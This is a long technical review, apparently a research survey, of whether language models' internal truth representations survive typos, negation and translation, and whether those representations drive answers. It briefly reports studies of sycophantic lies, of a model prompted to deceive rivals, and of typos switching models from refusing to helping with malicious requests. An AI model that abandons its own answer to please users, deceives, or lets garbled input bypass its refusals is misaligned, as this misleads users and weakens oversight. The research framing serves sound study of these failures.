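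At layer 7, the flipping direction explained about 38% of the variance related to truth, and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12 they explained about 33% each, and in later layers the general direction explained more. If these shares reflect the squared lengths of s and g, the formula predicts reversed scores at layer 7, chance performance at layer 12 and success in later layers. A researcher who looked only at layer 7 would have concluded that the model has no general truth direction, although one is clearly present a few layers later.

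### Transfer to other logical forms and to questions

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attribute probes' failures on negation to the model. They trained four kinds of probe on plain statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes transferred on more topics in more capable models.

| Model | Topics with successful transfer |
|---|---|
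| Llama 2 7B, base and chat | 0 of 6 |
| Llama 2 13B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and instruct | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, base | 5 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, instruct | 6 of 6 |

The kind of probe made little difference from Llama 2 13B Chat onwards. Bao and colleagues infer that simple probes are good enough, and that weaker models don't represent truth consistently across negation.

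The trend is informative, but the bar for success was low, because any AUC above 0.5 counted. The choice of layer also matters. Bao and colleagues read Llama 3.1 8B at about layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions equally strong, so the probe may have failed on two topics in that model because the layer was slightly too early. Bao and colleagues chose the layer where true and false statements were furthest apart relative to the spread within each group, but a large separation doesn't guarantee that a probe will transfer.

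Probes trained on simple statements also transferred to statements joined by "and" or "or" in Llama 3.1 8B, though on three topics they did worse with "or". They transferred to exam and trivia questions as well. To check that the probes weren't creating a truth direction by themselves, Bao and colleagues replaced the model's parameters with random numbers. On simple statements about animals, the AUC of the four probes fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58, so the separation of true from false statements comes from what the model learned in training.

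### General and specific truth directions can coexist

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.3 70B on five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts within fiction, and ethical behaviour. Probes trained on any one of these worked well on the others.

The same probes failed on sycophantic lies, in which a model gives up its own answer to agree with the user. To collect these, Ying and colleagues asked the model science and mathematics questions with no added context, then repeated each question with a biography in which the user claimed expertise and stated an answer, such as a mathematics PhD who believes the answer is A. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a lie and compared these cases with ones where the model kept its original answer. Probes trained on a single kind of truth had an AUC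 of only about 0.55 on these lies.

Probes had similar trouble when a prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest. Ying and colleagues counted true statements as lies in this setting, because the user expected false ones. A probe trained on this dataset had an AUC of about 0.28 on the five ordinary kinds of truth. One would expect this if the probe had partly learned literal truth with the labels reversed.

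A single linear probe trained on all the domains together did well on every one, about as well as the best separate probes. So one direction does work across all of them, even though training on one domain doesn't find it. Ying and colleagues conclude that failed transfer is not evidence against a general truth direction.

They then looked for both general and domain-specific truth directions. They trained a probe on all domains, removed its direction from the activations, trained a new probe on what remained, and repeated the process. The first direction was 85% to 100% accurate, depending on the domain. After removing several general directions, they trained probes on single domains. These still worked on their own domain but were close to chance on others. So general and specific truth directions can exist in the same model, and a probe trained on one domain may pick up a mixture of them.

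However, the general direction may not correspond to a single feature in the model. Suppose only the first number in an activation separates true from false statements about cities, and only the second separates honest answers from sycophantic ones. A probe that adds the two numbers can handle both tasks, although the model has no shared feature for them. Ying and colleagues accept that their general directions may be sums of specific ones. This could also explain why pushing activations along the general direction didn't make answers more truthful.

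Further training can make the directions for specific kinds of truth less similar. In the base version of Llama 70B, probes trained on other kinds of truth had an AUC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies, compared with 0.62 in the chat version. A transferred probe can therefore lose accuracy because further training has changed how the model arranges the information.

### Measuring the similarity of two probes

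The usual way to compare two truth directions is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. Truth directions from different tasks often have low cosines, and some researchers have taken this as evidence that models have no common representation of truth. The cosine gives equal weight to every dimension of the activation, including those that barely vary. Ying and colleagues estimate that their data effectively vary along fewer than 100 dimensions out of 8,192. They weight the comparison by the covariance matrix Σ of the test activations, which records how much the numbers vary and how they vary together:

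similarity(A, B) = (w_A · Σ w_B) / √((w_A · Σ w_A) × (w_B · Σ w_B))

Two probes with the weights (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine of −0.8, so they seem to point in nearly opposite directions. But if the two numbers in the activation are uncorrelated, with variances of 100 and 0.01, the weighted similarity is 99.91/100.09, or about 0.998. The probes would rank almost all statements in the same order, because their weights differ only on the second number, which hardly varies.

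Across pairs of datasets, the weighted similarity accounted for 98% of the variation in the AUC of transferred probes, while the ordinary cosine accounted for 56%. A low cosine is therefore poor evidence that two truth directions have nothing in common.

The 98% is less surprising given that the formula measures the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test statements. One probe was trained on the test domain and was almost always right there, so if the transferred probe's scores closely follow its scores, the transferred probe must be nearly as good. The formula also requires a probe trained on the test domain, so it is better for explaining a transfer result than for predicting one on a kind of statement nobody has labelled.

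### How Haller and colleagues respond

None of this applies directly to Haller and colleagues, who refit their probes and so don't need a direction that holds for both the plain and the edited statements.

Their success with negated statements supports this design, because it shows that refitting a probe can show a model's representation to be intact when a transferred probe would have suggested it had failed. But refitting did not remove the declines for the other edits, as it should have if all probe failures were failures of transfer.

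In other studies, too, refitting a probe doesn't always recover everything. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on statements about how many of two cities are in a country. Its AUC was only 0.57 on similar statements about five cities, while a probe trained on the five-city statements reached 0.82. The first probe had therefore missed a lot of information, but even the second did much worse than probes for simple facts, which are nearly perfect. Counting five cities is harder, so the model itself may often have been uncertain.

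### A refitted probe sets only a lower bound

If a refitted probe has an AUC of 0.80 on new statements, the activations contain at least enough information for that score, and a better probe might reach 0.90. A low score therefore doesn't prove that the information is gone. Haller and colleagues' argument holds only if the gap between the refitted probe and the best possible probe is small, or at least about the same for plain and edited statements.

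Bao and colleagues trained probes on exam questions from MMLU and tested them on other MMLU questions. These probes generally had a lower AUC on MMLU than probes trained on simple factual statements, so the activations must have contained information that the MMLU-trained probes missed. One likely reason is a lack of training data. The researchers took 50 questions from each of 57 subjects, paired each question with two answers, and trained each probe on 70% of the question-answer pairs, or about 4,000 examples. An activation in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers, so the probe had about as many weights as examples and could easily fit chance patterns in the training set.

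The shortfall can also grow as the signal gets weaker, which would make an edit look more damaging than it is. Suppose the activations of true and false statements form two round clouds of equal size, and a probe uses the difference between their averages, estimated from n statements. If the clouds vary equally in d dimensions, the probe's AUC on new statements is approximately

AUC = Φ( z / √(1 + 2d / (n·z²)) )

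Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and z is the value for which Φ(z) equals the best AUC any probe could reach. Training on five sixths of the True-False statements gives n ≈ 5,070. The table shows what happens if an edit lowers the best possible AUC from 0.98 to 0.90.

| Dimensions with equal variation | AUC on plain statements | AUC on edited statements | Apparent fall |
|---|---|---|---|
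| 100 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.08 |
| 4,096 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.14 |
| 8,192 | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.17 |

In the worst case here, the measured fall is about twice the real one. Activations vary much more in some dimensions than in others. If Ying and colleagues' estimate of fewer than 100 effective dimensions applies, the first row is the most realistic and the distortion is negligible. But a probe trained on all the dimensions can still fit noise in the ones that don't matter. Haller and colleagues did little to prevent this, since they trained every probe for five passes through the data with no penalty on large weights.

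The results for their largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, give some reason to suspect a problem with the probe. The non-linear probe has a steeper slope than P(True) on all four datasets, ranging from −1.53 to −5.30, compared with −0.37 to −1.36 for P(True). In the 8-billion-parameter model, P(True) has the steeper slope on all four. Both measures use the same perplexities within a model, so if Haller and colleagues scaled AUC the same way for both, a different spread of perplexity can't explain the reversal.

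They suggest that larger models may have less robust representations. A simpler possibility is that a probe is harder to fit to longer activations. With 8,192 numbers per activation, the non-linear probe has about 2.1 million weights to learn from a few thousand statements. Its AUC of 0.98 on plain statements doesn't rule this out, because a strong signal is easy to find even with too little data.

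Probing only the layer that worked best on plain statements could lower the bound further. Poulis and colleagues found that truth became readable at later layers when the model had to count or calculate. If working out a misspelt word also takes a few extra layers, the best layer for plain text may be too early for text with typos. Repeating the probes at every layer would test this with little effort.

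### Refitting can create differences of its own

Refitting also makes two conditions harder to compare, because both the activations and the probe change. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) uses a game to demonstrate the problem. The prompt gives Llama 3.1 8B a secret value of 0 or 1 and instructions to deceive rivals. A user who claims to be an ally or a rival then asks for the value. Jayabahu wrote 15 versions of the instructions, trained probes on conversations with allies to read the secret value, and tested them on conversations with rivals.

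When Jayabahu refitted the probe for each version, AUC ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, as if some instructions had reversed the model's representation of the truth. Jayabahu then applied the probe from one reference version, unchanged, to the other 14, and its AUC ranged only from 0.875 to 1.000. For one version, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the transferred probe 0.986 on the same conversations, though both had been perfect on new conversations with allies.

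This case applies only partly to Haller and colleagues' results. Jayabahu's probes were trained on conversations with allies and tested on conversations with rivals, and the labels for allies couldn't distinguish the true value from the answer the instructions called for. Haller and colleagues trained and tested each probe on statements with the same edit. Their AUC is most comparable to Jayabahu's test on new conversations with allies, where the refitted probe was perfect. The change from allies to rivals caused the drop to 0.080, so that drop can't explain Haller and colleagues' results.

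If a probe trained on plain statements has an AUC of 0.96 and a new probe trained on misspelt statements has an AUC of 0.85, the difference could come from a change in the activations, a change in how well the probe was fitted, or both. Testing the first probe on the misspelt statements as well would help to separate these causes.

| Transferred probe on edited statements | Refitted probe | Most likely explanation |
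|---|---|---|
| High AUC | High AUC | The separation survives in the same form |
| Low AUC | High AUC | The separation survives in a different form |
| High AUC | Low AUC | The refit missed information that is present |
| Low AUC | Low AUC | The separation is weaker, or neither probe can read it at this token and layer |

The second row is also plausible. When Jayabahu moved probes to a task in which the model had to infer the value instead of finding it in the prompt, a transferred probe fell to 0.282, while refitted probes reached 1.000. Neither transferring nor refitting is better in general. Haller and colleagues give only refitted results for their edits, so the last two rows are hard to tell apart.

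### How far a typo's effect spreads

A probe that reads a single token depends on that token's state. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, measured how much a typo changes the activations around it. In 100 prompts of 100 to 300 words, they replaced a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard, choosing typos that left the number of tokens unchanged. At the misspelt token, the activation rotated by an average of 43 to 56 degrees, depending on the model and layer, while its length stayed about the same. The effect on later tokens faded quickly. In Llama 3.1 8B, it fell below 15% of its original size within about ten tokens, and two other models showed a similar pattern.

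Some of the rotation at the typo is inevitable, because the model is processing a different token there. How the rotation fades over later tokens is more important for probes. A typo ten tokens before the end of a message rotated the final activation by only 4.7 degrees. But when David and colleagues changed "What is the capital of France?" to "What is the capital of Crance?", the activation at the end of the message rotated by 44.2 degrees, more than the average difference of 34.6 degrees between two unrelated prompts. The model still replied that the user probably meant France and that the capital is Paris, so a large rotation doesn't mean the model has lost the information.

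Haller and colleagues read the last token of each statement, and their True-False statements are about as short as this question. In "Berlin is a city in France", every word is within ten tokens of the end. One random character error has about a 23% chance of hitting "France", and five errors have about a 73% chance of hitting it at least once.

A refitted probe could adjust if every typo rotated the activations in the same way, but random typos probably don't. They damage different words at different distances from the end of the statement, so the noise they add varies from one statement to the next. This noise can hide the difference between true and false statements at the last token, even if the model recovers the meaning a few tokens later.

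A more complex probe may not help. When David and colleagues replaced their linear probe with a neural network that read the same token, the new probe was just as sensitive to typos. So although Haller and colleagues' linear and non-linear probes had similar slopes, there could still be a problem with the token that both probes read.

The measurements don't show how much of the decline in truth probes' performance comes from nearby damage. David and colleagues trained their probes to detect malicious requests, which often leave clues throughout a message, while the truth of a short statement may depend on one word. Their probe was also transferred, and a bundle of typing errors lowered its AUC only from 0.9980 to 0.9925. They measured the rotation only for typos that didn't change the number of tokens. Haller and colleagues also inserted and deleted letters, which can split a word into several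 unfamiliar tokens and may have a longer-lasting effect.

### Evidence that the damage isn't only local

P(True) is the best evidence in Haller and colleagues' results against the view that the probe fails. The model produces its answer about 20 tokens after the statement ends, when most of a typo's effect should have faded, but P(True) still declined in most models.

But P(True) can fall for other reasons. Haller and colleagues found that P(True) dropped noticeably on negated statements, even though refitted probes separated those statements as well as before. The model had the information at the end of the statement but used it poorly when asked. The same could happen with typos, so a decline in P(True) can't confirm that the activations have lost the distinction. The results for the 70-billion-parameter model are also closer to what local damage would produce, since its P(True) slopes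 are much shallower than the slopes of the probes at the last token.

MMLU's three high-school history topics have statements roughly eight times as long as a typical MMLU statement, so random errors are less likely to fall near the end. In a statement of 240 tokens, five random errors have only about a 19% chance of putting at least one among the last ten tokens. If damage near the end of a statement were the whole explanation, these topics should have been among the most robust. Instead, their slopes were among the steepest, at −1.80 to −2.04, compared with about −0.7 for a typical topic.

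This counts against a purely local explanation, though less strongly than it seems. Each topic's slope combines all the edits, including stray punctuation every few characters, which reaches the end of even the longest statement. A few typos barely raise the average perplexity of a long passage, so a small fall in AUC can produce a steep slope. Results for typos alone, grouped by their distance from the last token, would be much more informative.

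Damage near the readout position is harder to use as an explanation for translation and inverted word order, which lowered AUC without introducing misspelt tokens. Inversion does change which word comes last, and the model may need another token or two to put the claim together. But a French statement can end with the name of the same country as its English original, so something else must contribute to the decline under translation, whether it is weaker knowledge in French, translation errors or a poor probe fit.

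### The missing experiment

Neither Haller and colleagues nor David and colleagues tested whether a probe can still read truth a little after a typo. Researchers could test this by adding the same neutral text after every statement, plain or edited, and refitting the truth probe at the last token of that text. David and colleagues used such a suffix, about 30 tokens long, to repair their detector of malicious requests. For truth, the suffix shouldn't include a question about whether the statement is correct. When Poulis and colleagues framed simple factual statements with that question, the truth direction became almost perpendicular to the original one, so the question could affect the result as much as the distance from the typo does.

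Reading several tokens would be a useful second test, because a model may not carry information about whether a statement is true forward into unrelated text. Taking a plain average over the tokens would weaken the signal in short statements. In "Berlin is a city in France", only the last of the six tokens can reflect whether the claim is true, so averaging leaves a sixth of the signal. A probe that learns which tokens to weight most heavily would avoid this. Both tests should use the best layer for each edit and put all versions of a fact together in either the training data or the test data.

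If adding a suffix restores AUC, the typo may have disturbed only the tokens near it. But the extra tokens also give the model more computation for recalling the fact, and even meaningless filler improved Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers. Varying the suffix length could help distinguish these explanations.

| Explanation for the lower AUC | Suffix of about 10 tokens | Suffix of several hundred tokens |
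|---|---|---|
| Damage near the last token | Most of the loss disappears | Little further improvement |
| Slow or interrupted recall | Some of the loss disappears | AUC may keep improving |
| Knowledge tied to familiar wording | Little change | Little change |

Plain statements need the same suffixes, because longer text could also change their AUC. Translated statements would be a good control because they contain no typos. If a short suffix restored their AUC as much as it did for misspelt statements, damage near the typos would be the wrong explanation for both.

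## Do a model's answers and its internal states fail together?

Haller and colleagues think brittle representations probably cause brittle answers. If so, the two should fail on the same inputs. A typo that changes a model's answer should usually also disturb the internal signal that separates true from false, and repairing that signal should repair the answer. If the cause is scoring or recall instead, the signal should often stay intact when the answer changes. Several studies test parts of this prediction, but none compares a truthfulness probe with the model's answers on each question under the same edits.

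### The four combinations

A researcher can take questions that a model answers correctly, edit them, and check both the model's new answer and a truthfulness probe's reading of the matching statement. Each question then falls into one of four groups, depending on whether the answer is right and whether the probe's reading is right.

| | Internal signal stable | Internal signal unstable |
|---|---|---|
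| Answer stable | The knowledge withstands the edit | The model doesn't depend on this signal, or the probe misreads it |
| Answer unstable | The model fails to recall or use what it has stored, or the scoring is wrong | Brittle knowledge could explain both failures, but so could an edit that destroyed the meaning |

The brittle-knowledge view predicts many questions in the bottom right cell, but some will land there by chance. If an edit changes 20 of 100 answers and 20 of 100 probe readings, and the two are unrelated, both will change on about four questions. An overlap of 16 would be good evidence of a link. The averages could be the same in both cases, so telling the cases apart requires a question-by-question comparison.

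Even if a model's answers and a probe of its internal state usually failed on the same prompts, that wouldn't show that one failure causes the other. A severe typo might make the probe fail at the last token and separately make the question harder to interpret. To find out whether the internal state affects the answer, researchers have to change that state and see whether the answer changes.

*Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) makes the comparison on a small scale. Llama 3.2 3B had to count repeated tokens, and the correct count was 10. For each of five wordings of the instruction, the researchers recorded the model's answer and the number that best matched its activation at the input to layer 26, one of the last layers.

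| Wording | Number before layer 26 | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 14 |
| "How many" | 10 | 10 |
| "Tally" | 8 | 10 |
| "List first" | 8 | 8 |
| "Simple" | 8 | 8 |

If the internal state and the answer are each classified as right or wrong, rather than stable or unstable, all four combinations occur. Under the original wording, the number decoded just before layer 26 was correct but the model answered 14, while under "tally" the decoded number was wrong but the model answered correctly. This is a single counting task, not a test of stored facts, and two activations that both decode to 10 can differ in other ways. Still, it shows that a reading from one layer can disagree with the answer, even near the end of the model.

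### Questions the model answers correctly

Haller and colleagues asked whether the internal signal is more robust for questions a model can answer. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, using the standard method of comparing the probabilities of the answer options, and kept the questions the model got right. AUC was consistently higher on these than on the full set, but it did not decline more slowly as the text became less expected.

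| Measure | Slope, all questions | Slope, correctly answered questions |
|---|---|---|
| Non-linear probe | −0.53 | −0.67 |
| P(True) | −0.59 | −0.67 |

They conclude that representations degrade equally whether or not the model can answer a question. Their comparison of topics is consistent with this. Topics with higher benchmark scores generally had higher AUC on the original text, but robustness varied among high-scoring topics. For example, sociology was more robust than marketing.

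However, Haller and colleagues measured the model's correctness in one run on the original questions. They don't report its benchmark answers to the edited questions, so they can't tell whether the answers and probes failed together. When the probe fails on a misspelt question, the model may also have answered that version wrong, which would support their view, or it may have answered correctly, which would count against it.

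The two slopes would also be fairly similar anyway, because the full set contains all the correctly answered questions. Comparing right answers with wrong ones would be a sharper test. Some of the right answers are lucky guesses. If a model knows 60% of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest, it gets 70% right, and one in seven of its correct answers is a guess. The correctly answered questions also start with a higher AUC, so their AUC can fall further.

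They could have tested this more directly by counting how often the probe and P(True) failed on the same edited statements, since they computed both scores for each statement. However, they report only the AUC for each edited dataset. Within the Llama family, even these summary scores don't change together. P(True) became slightly more robust as models grew, while the non-linear probe's slope became much steeper in the 70-billion-parameter model. That would be surprising if the signal the probe reads were driving the answers, although a poorly fitted probe could also explain it.

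Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) followed individual answers in *Hallucination-R1*. They trained a small model to reword factual questions, rewarding it when the new wording kept the meaning but led another model to a wrong answer. They then tested the rewordings on questions each model had originally answered correctly. The results below are for PopQA, a set of factual questions.

| Model | Wrong after one rewording | Wrong after at least one of five |
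|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.5% | 80.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 46.3% | 60.8% |
| GPT-5 | 8.3% | 17.6% |

These rates are higher than ordinary rewording would produce, because the small model learned to find wordings that cause failures. DeepSeek-V3 judged whether each rewording kept the original meaning, both in training and in the test, so the small model may also have learned to write rewordings that DeepSeek-V3 wrongly accepts. If a model's first answer was a lucky guess, it could easily have changed even when the same wording was used again.

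In some case studies, Yu and colleagues also compared the model's preference for the right answer's token with its preference for the wrong one at each layer. In their main example, a rewording shifted that preference from the right token to the wrong one. This puts the example in the bottom right cell, but the last layers had to match the answer because they produce it. It would be more informative to know how early the preferences diverge across many questions, and whether a truthfulness probe changes at the same point.

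### When probes survive negation and P(True) does not

Negation is the clearest case of a stable internal signal with unstable answers. Haller and colleagues found that refitted probes kept their AUC on negated statements while P(True) dropped, even though average perplexity didn't change. The information seems to have been present in the model's internal states but badly used in its answers, though this isn't strictly brittleness, because negation changes a statement's meaning.

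A weaker reading is that the activations for "Berlin is not a city in France" encode only that Berlin and France don't belong together. In negated sentences, a mismatch means that the statement is true. A refitted probe can learn this reversed rule from its labelled examples, even if the model doesn't represent how "not" changes the sentence's meaning. P(True) gets no such training. The probe's success therefore shows that the model still encodes the fact about Berlin, but not that it represents the truth of the negated statement.

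A probe that works on both plain and negated statements would be better evidence, because the reversed rule would fail on half of them. Poulis and colleagues found that probes trained on plain statements did well on negated ones by the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B. So this model probably represents the truth of many negated statements, and P(True) falls at least partly because the model fails to use that information.

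### Typos that move activations but not answers

Typos can also change a model's activations a lot without changing its answer. David and colleagues took 50 ordinary requests and 50 malicious ones and compared three models' replies before and after adding typos. The light version had about three character edits per message, mostly near the end, and the heavy version had a typo in every second word. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether each pair of replies matched in content, depth and the decision to help or refuse.

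The replies were equivalent in 82% to 96% of pairs with light errors and 50% to 76% with heavy errors, depending on the model and the type of request. Across both levels, the judge found that the models had understood the request in the same way in 94.6% of pairs but had given equivalent replies in only 76.6%. So in at least 18% of pairs, a model understood the request in the same way but replied differently.

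Some of those differences are minor, since a shorter or less detailed reply counts as different even if it is correct. But in 27 of the 294 judged pairs with malicious requests, the model switched between refusing and helping. It became more cautious in 12 of these and more compliant in 15, and the switches to compliance came mostly from heavy errors.

David and colleagues measured a large rotation in the activations at misspelt tokens, but the replies stayed stable when the errors were light. When they misspelt two words in a request for a phishing email, the activation at the end of the message rotated by 31.6 degrees, but the model refused in exactly the same words. Apart from a few examples like this, they measured rotation and replies on different sets of prompts, so they can't say whether the messages with the largest rotations were also the ones whose replies changed.

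A large rotation doesn't have to affect a probe either. If a probe reads only the first of an activation's 4,096 numbers, a typo can change all the others without affecting the probe's score. Light errors barely lowered the AUC of David and colleagues' detector of malicious requests. So these results mostly belong in the top left cell of the table, with a stable answer and a largely stable signal, even though the activations moved.

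### A signal that predicts recall

Truthfulness probes usually classify finished statements. In *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025) looked for a signal before the model produces the fact. They gave Gemma 2 2B unfinished sentences about films, songs, cities and football players, such as "The director of the movie Inception is", and trained linear probes on the last token to predict whether the model would recall the answer.

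The probes were trained only on unmodified prompts and then tested on modified ones. Random guessing would give an accuracy of about 0.51.

| Change to the test prompt | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.820 | 0.896 |
| Single quotation marks around the name | 0.802 | 0.882 |
| Double quotation marks around the name | 0.797 | 0.877 |
| Unrelated sentence in front | 0.791 | 0.871 |
| Matching question in front | 0.756 | 0.856 |
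| Facts about other names in front | 0.753 | 0.845 |
| Other facts about the same name in front | 0.650 | 0.771 |

Adding quotation marks lowered the probe's accuracy by about two percentage points, so the signal is robust to small changes of format. Putting the question "Who is the director of the movie Inception?" before the sentence lowered it by more than six. The final sentence and the token that the probe read were the same with and without the question, so the earlier text had changed the activation at that token.

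The larger drops may partly reflect real changes in what the model could recall. Reading other facts about Inception might make it more likely to recall the director. If Tamoyan and colleagues kept the labels from the unmodified prompts, a probe that correctly detected this improvement would score lower. The probes were also transferred, so the signal may still be present in a different direction.

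The criterion for labeling a fact as known was also loose. A fact counted as known if more of the answer's tokens ranked among the model's 500 most likely predictions than in the bottom 30% of its vocabulary. The right name could rank 400th, and the model would then almost certainly write something else. The probe therefore predicts whether the answer ranks fairly high among the model's predictions, which is a weaker property than whether the model will give it.

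### Whether the model uses the signal

A stable or unstable probe reading matters for the answer only if the model uses the information behind it. Ying and colleagues tested this by adding truth directions to the activations of Llama 3.1 8B at layer 15. They had 1,024 factual questions, and for each one they paired the correct answer with a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. They measured

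gap = log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

before and after the change. Directions that were specific to one kind of truth raised the gap by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. Because the gap is a difference of logarithms, an increase of 0.05 multiplies the ratio of the two probabilities by e^0.05, or about 1.05. A decrease of 0.07 multiplies it by about 0.93. So one kind of direction made the correct answer about 5% more likely relative to the wrong one, and the other made it about 7% less likely.

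The changes rarely turned a wrong answer into a right one. They had little effect where the model initially favoured the wrong answer and the most effect where it was already confident in the right one. The specific directions that helped made the wrong answer less probable but left the probability of the correct answer unchanged, so they would not have made the model more likely to produce the correct answer when writing freely.

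Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction did harm because it mixes factual truth with sycophancy, while the questions were purely factual. The direction for sycophantic lies alone did even more harm. If the general direction is just the sum of specific ones, a probe could read it accurately even though the model never uses it.

Truth directions can still affect a model's answers. When Marks and Tegmark added one to LLaMA-2's activations, the change strongly affected whether the model labelled a statement TRUE or FALSE. A model may rely on a truth signal more when it judges a finished statement than when it produces a name. If so, a typo that weakens the signal could hurt performance more on P(True) and other true-or-false tests than on open questions. Haller and colleagues read activations but didn't change them, so it is unclear whether the model relies on the separation that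 their probes lost.

### How models repair misspelt words

The causal evidence is better for an earlier stage, where the model identifies the words in its input. Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) argue in *From Tokens to Words* that models have an "inner lexicon" they use to recognise words from their pieces. The researchers split common words such as "cats" into pieces such as "ca" and "ts", and checked whether the activation for the last piece came to match the model's vector for the whole word.

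In Llama 2 7B, the correct word was the closest match to the activation for more than 80% of split words at the best layer (around layer 15 of 32), and for 93.2% in at least one layer. When Kaplan and colleagues instead swapped, deleted or inserted a letter, the figures fell to about 40% and 66%. The model therefore repairs many typos internally, but for about a third of the misspelt words, the correct word was not the closest match at any layer. This is a strict test, because an activation can carry much of a word's meaning even when another word is a closer match.

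Failure to repair a word could make both the model's answers and the probe readings unstable. If the model never works out that "Frence" means France, it will struggle to judge the statement or answer questions about it, even if it has stored the fact well. Timing also matters for the probe results, because the earliest layer that Haller and colleagues tried for most models was layer 16, about where Kaplan and colleagues found the most repaired words. By then, the model would have recognised many of the words it was going to recognise, but it might have needed a few more layers to judge the statement.

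In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether answers depend on this repair. They fed models correctly spelt questions one character at a time, instead of as the usual tokens, and measured how many of the original words they could decode from the activations. The table gives the range across four multiple-choice benchmarks.

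| Model | Loss of accuracy, percentage points | Words recovered at the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.5 to 7.8 | 96 to 97% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.3 to 9.1 | 51 to 55% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 30.8 to 35.8 | 56 to 71% |

Llama recovered more words than Qwen but lost far more accuracy, so the amount of recovery doesn't predict the answers across models. Yang and colleagues then removed the recovered words from the activations. If h is the activation for one character of a word and w is the direction for that word, they replaced h with

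h − (h·w) w

which removes everything along w if w has a length of 1. When they did this from the early layers onwards, accuracy dropped substantially. When they started in later layers, it hardly changed. In Llama, only about a quarter of the words were recoverable early on, yet removing those did most of the damage. Words that the model recovered later came too late to help with the answer.

Damaging an internal representation made the answers worse, which supports part of the case for an internal cause. But that representation was of word identity, not truth, and the input had no spelling mistakes. The experiment also suggests that a probe on a late layer could give normal results even though the representation was repaired too late to help the answer.

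Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, asked models to name a word from its definition, for example "cygnet" from "a young swan". They kept only the definitions that a model answered correctly, then inserted a random letter or digit into an important word, such as "youneg" for "young". To find neurons that respond to typos, they looked for ones that were more active on the misspelt text than on either the original text or correctly spelt text split into the same number of tokens.

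Tsuji and colleagues switched off the 0.5% of neurons that responded most to typos. In Gemma 2 2B, this reduced accuracy on misspelt definitions from 86% to 73%, while accuracy was 87% with random neurons switched off. Accuracy on definitions without typos also fell, from 100% to 84%, compared with 98% for random neurons. The loss relative to random neurons was therefore 14 percentage points with or without a typo, and in the 9-billion-parameter model it was 6 points in both cases. Tsuji and colleagues conclude that these neurons are important for fixing typos, but the neurons seem to help with language in general, as the researchers also suggest, so the results don't isolate a repair mechanism.

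Tsuji and colleagues also made one of the few comparisons between individual failures and successes, using 100 definitions where a typo had led to a wrong answer and 100 where it hadn't. When the answer stayed right, more of the typo neurons were in layers about 20% to 40% of the way through the model. When the answer was wrong, more of them were in the earliest layers, though only in the two larger Gemma models. The internal states therefore differed between the two groups, but the method can't distinguish neurons that repair a typo from neurons that the typo has disrupted, so the direction of cause remains open.

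### Copying internal states between prompts

A more direct way to test the causal claim is to take the internal state from one wording and put it into another. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, did something close to this with 12 prompt templates and small models of up to 4 billion parameters. They write Δh for the difference between the activations for two templates and g for the gradient, which measures how the log-probability of the correct answer responds to small changes in the activation. For small differences,

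|change in log-probability| ≤ |g| × |Δh|

Researchers compared the hidden states of Llama 3.2 3B on prompts with the same meaning and found that the size of the difference, |Δh|, grew from near 0 to about 70 across the layers. They argue that models push such prompts apart. When they forced Δh to zero at a chosen layer, the output consistently became less sensitive to the prompt template.

The growing distance is weak evidence on its own. Each layer adds to the activation, so activations tend to get longer, and the distance between two of them can grow even if the angle between them stays the same. The inequality also gives only an upper bound on the size of the predicted change in log-probability. If g is (0.1, 0) and Δh is (0, 70), the bound is 7, but the predicted change is zero because the two vectors are at right angles.

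Forcing Δh to zero is a real intervention, but its success is partly guaranteed. The next-token probabilities depend only on the last token's final activation, so if that activation is the same for both prompts, the outputs are identical. The result confirms that wording affects the answer through the activations, which had to be true anyway. It doesn't show which part of the activation matters, and it would look much the same whether the wording had disturbed a truth signal, the choice of answer letter or the expected format.

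Information can also be intact but unavailable where the model needs it. In *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026), models did worse when a passage came after the question and answer options than when it came first. They could recall the options at least as well in the worse order, so forgetting them didn't cause the drop. Because information flows only from left to right, the activations at the options can't contain anything from a passage that comes later. A probe that checked only whether the options were still represented would have missed this problem.

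*LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) has a stricter test for copied activations, designed for a different problem. The researchers copy the final token's activation from a prompt that states a constraint explicitly into two other prompts, one where the constraint applies and one where they have removed it. The copy counts as a repair only if it shifts the log-probability gap between the correct answer and a tempting shortcut by more than 1 where the constraint applies and by no more than 1 where it has been removed. This guards against copies that push every prompt towards the same answer.

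A similar test could settle whether a damaged truth signal causes wrong answers to misspelt statements. Researchers would start with statements that the model judges correctly when plain and incorrectly when misspelt. Using a truth direction w of length 1, they could replace the misspelt statement's last activation with

h(misspelt) + [(h(plain) − h(misspelt))·w] w

which restores the truth signal and leaves everything else as it was. They could then compare this with copying the whole activation, and use another statement with the same truth value as a control.

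| What restores the correct answer | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Restoring the truth signal alone | The damaged truth signal caused the error |
| Copying the whole activation, but not the truth signal alone | The typo damaged other information that the model needed |
| Neither | The cause lies at another token or layer, or in how the model turns its judgement into an answer |

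## Does wider training make knowledge hold across wordings?

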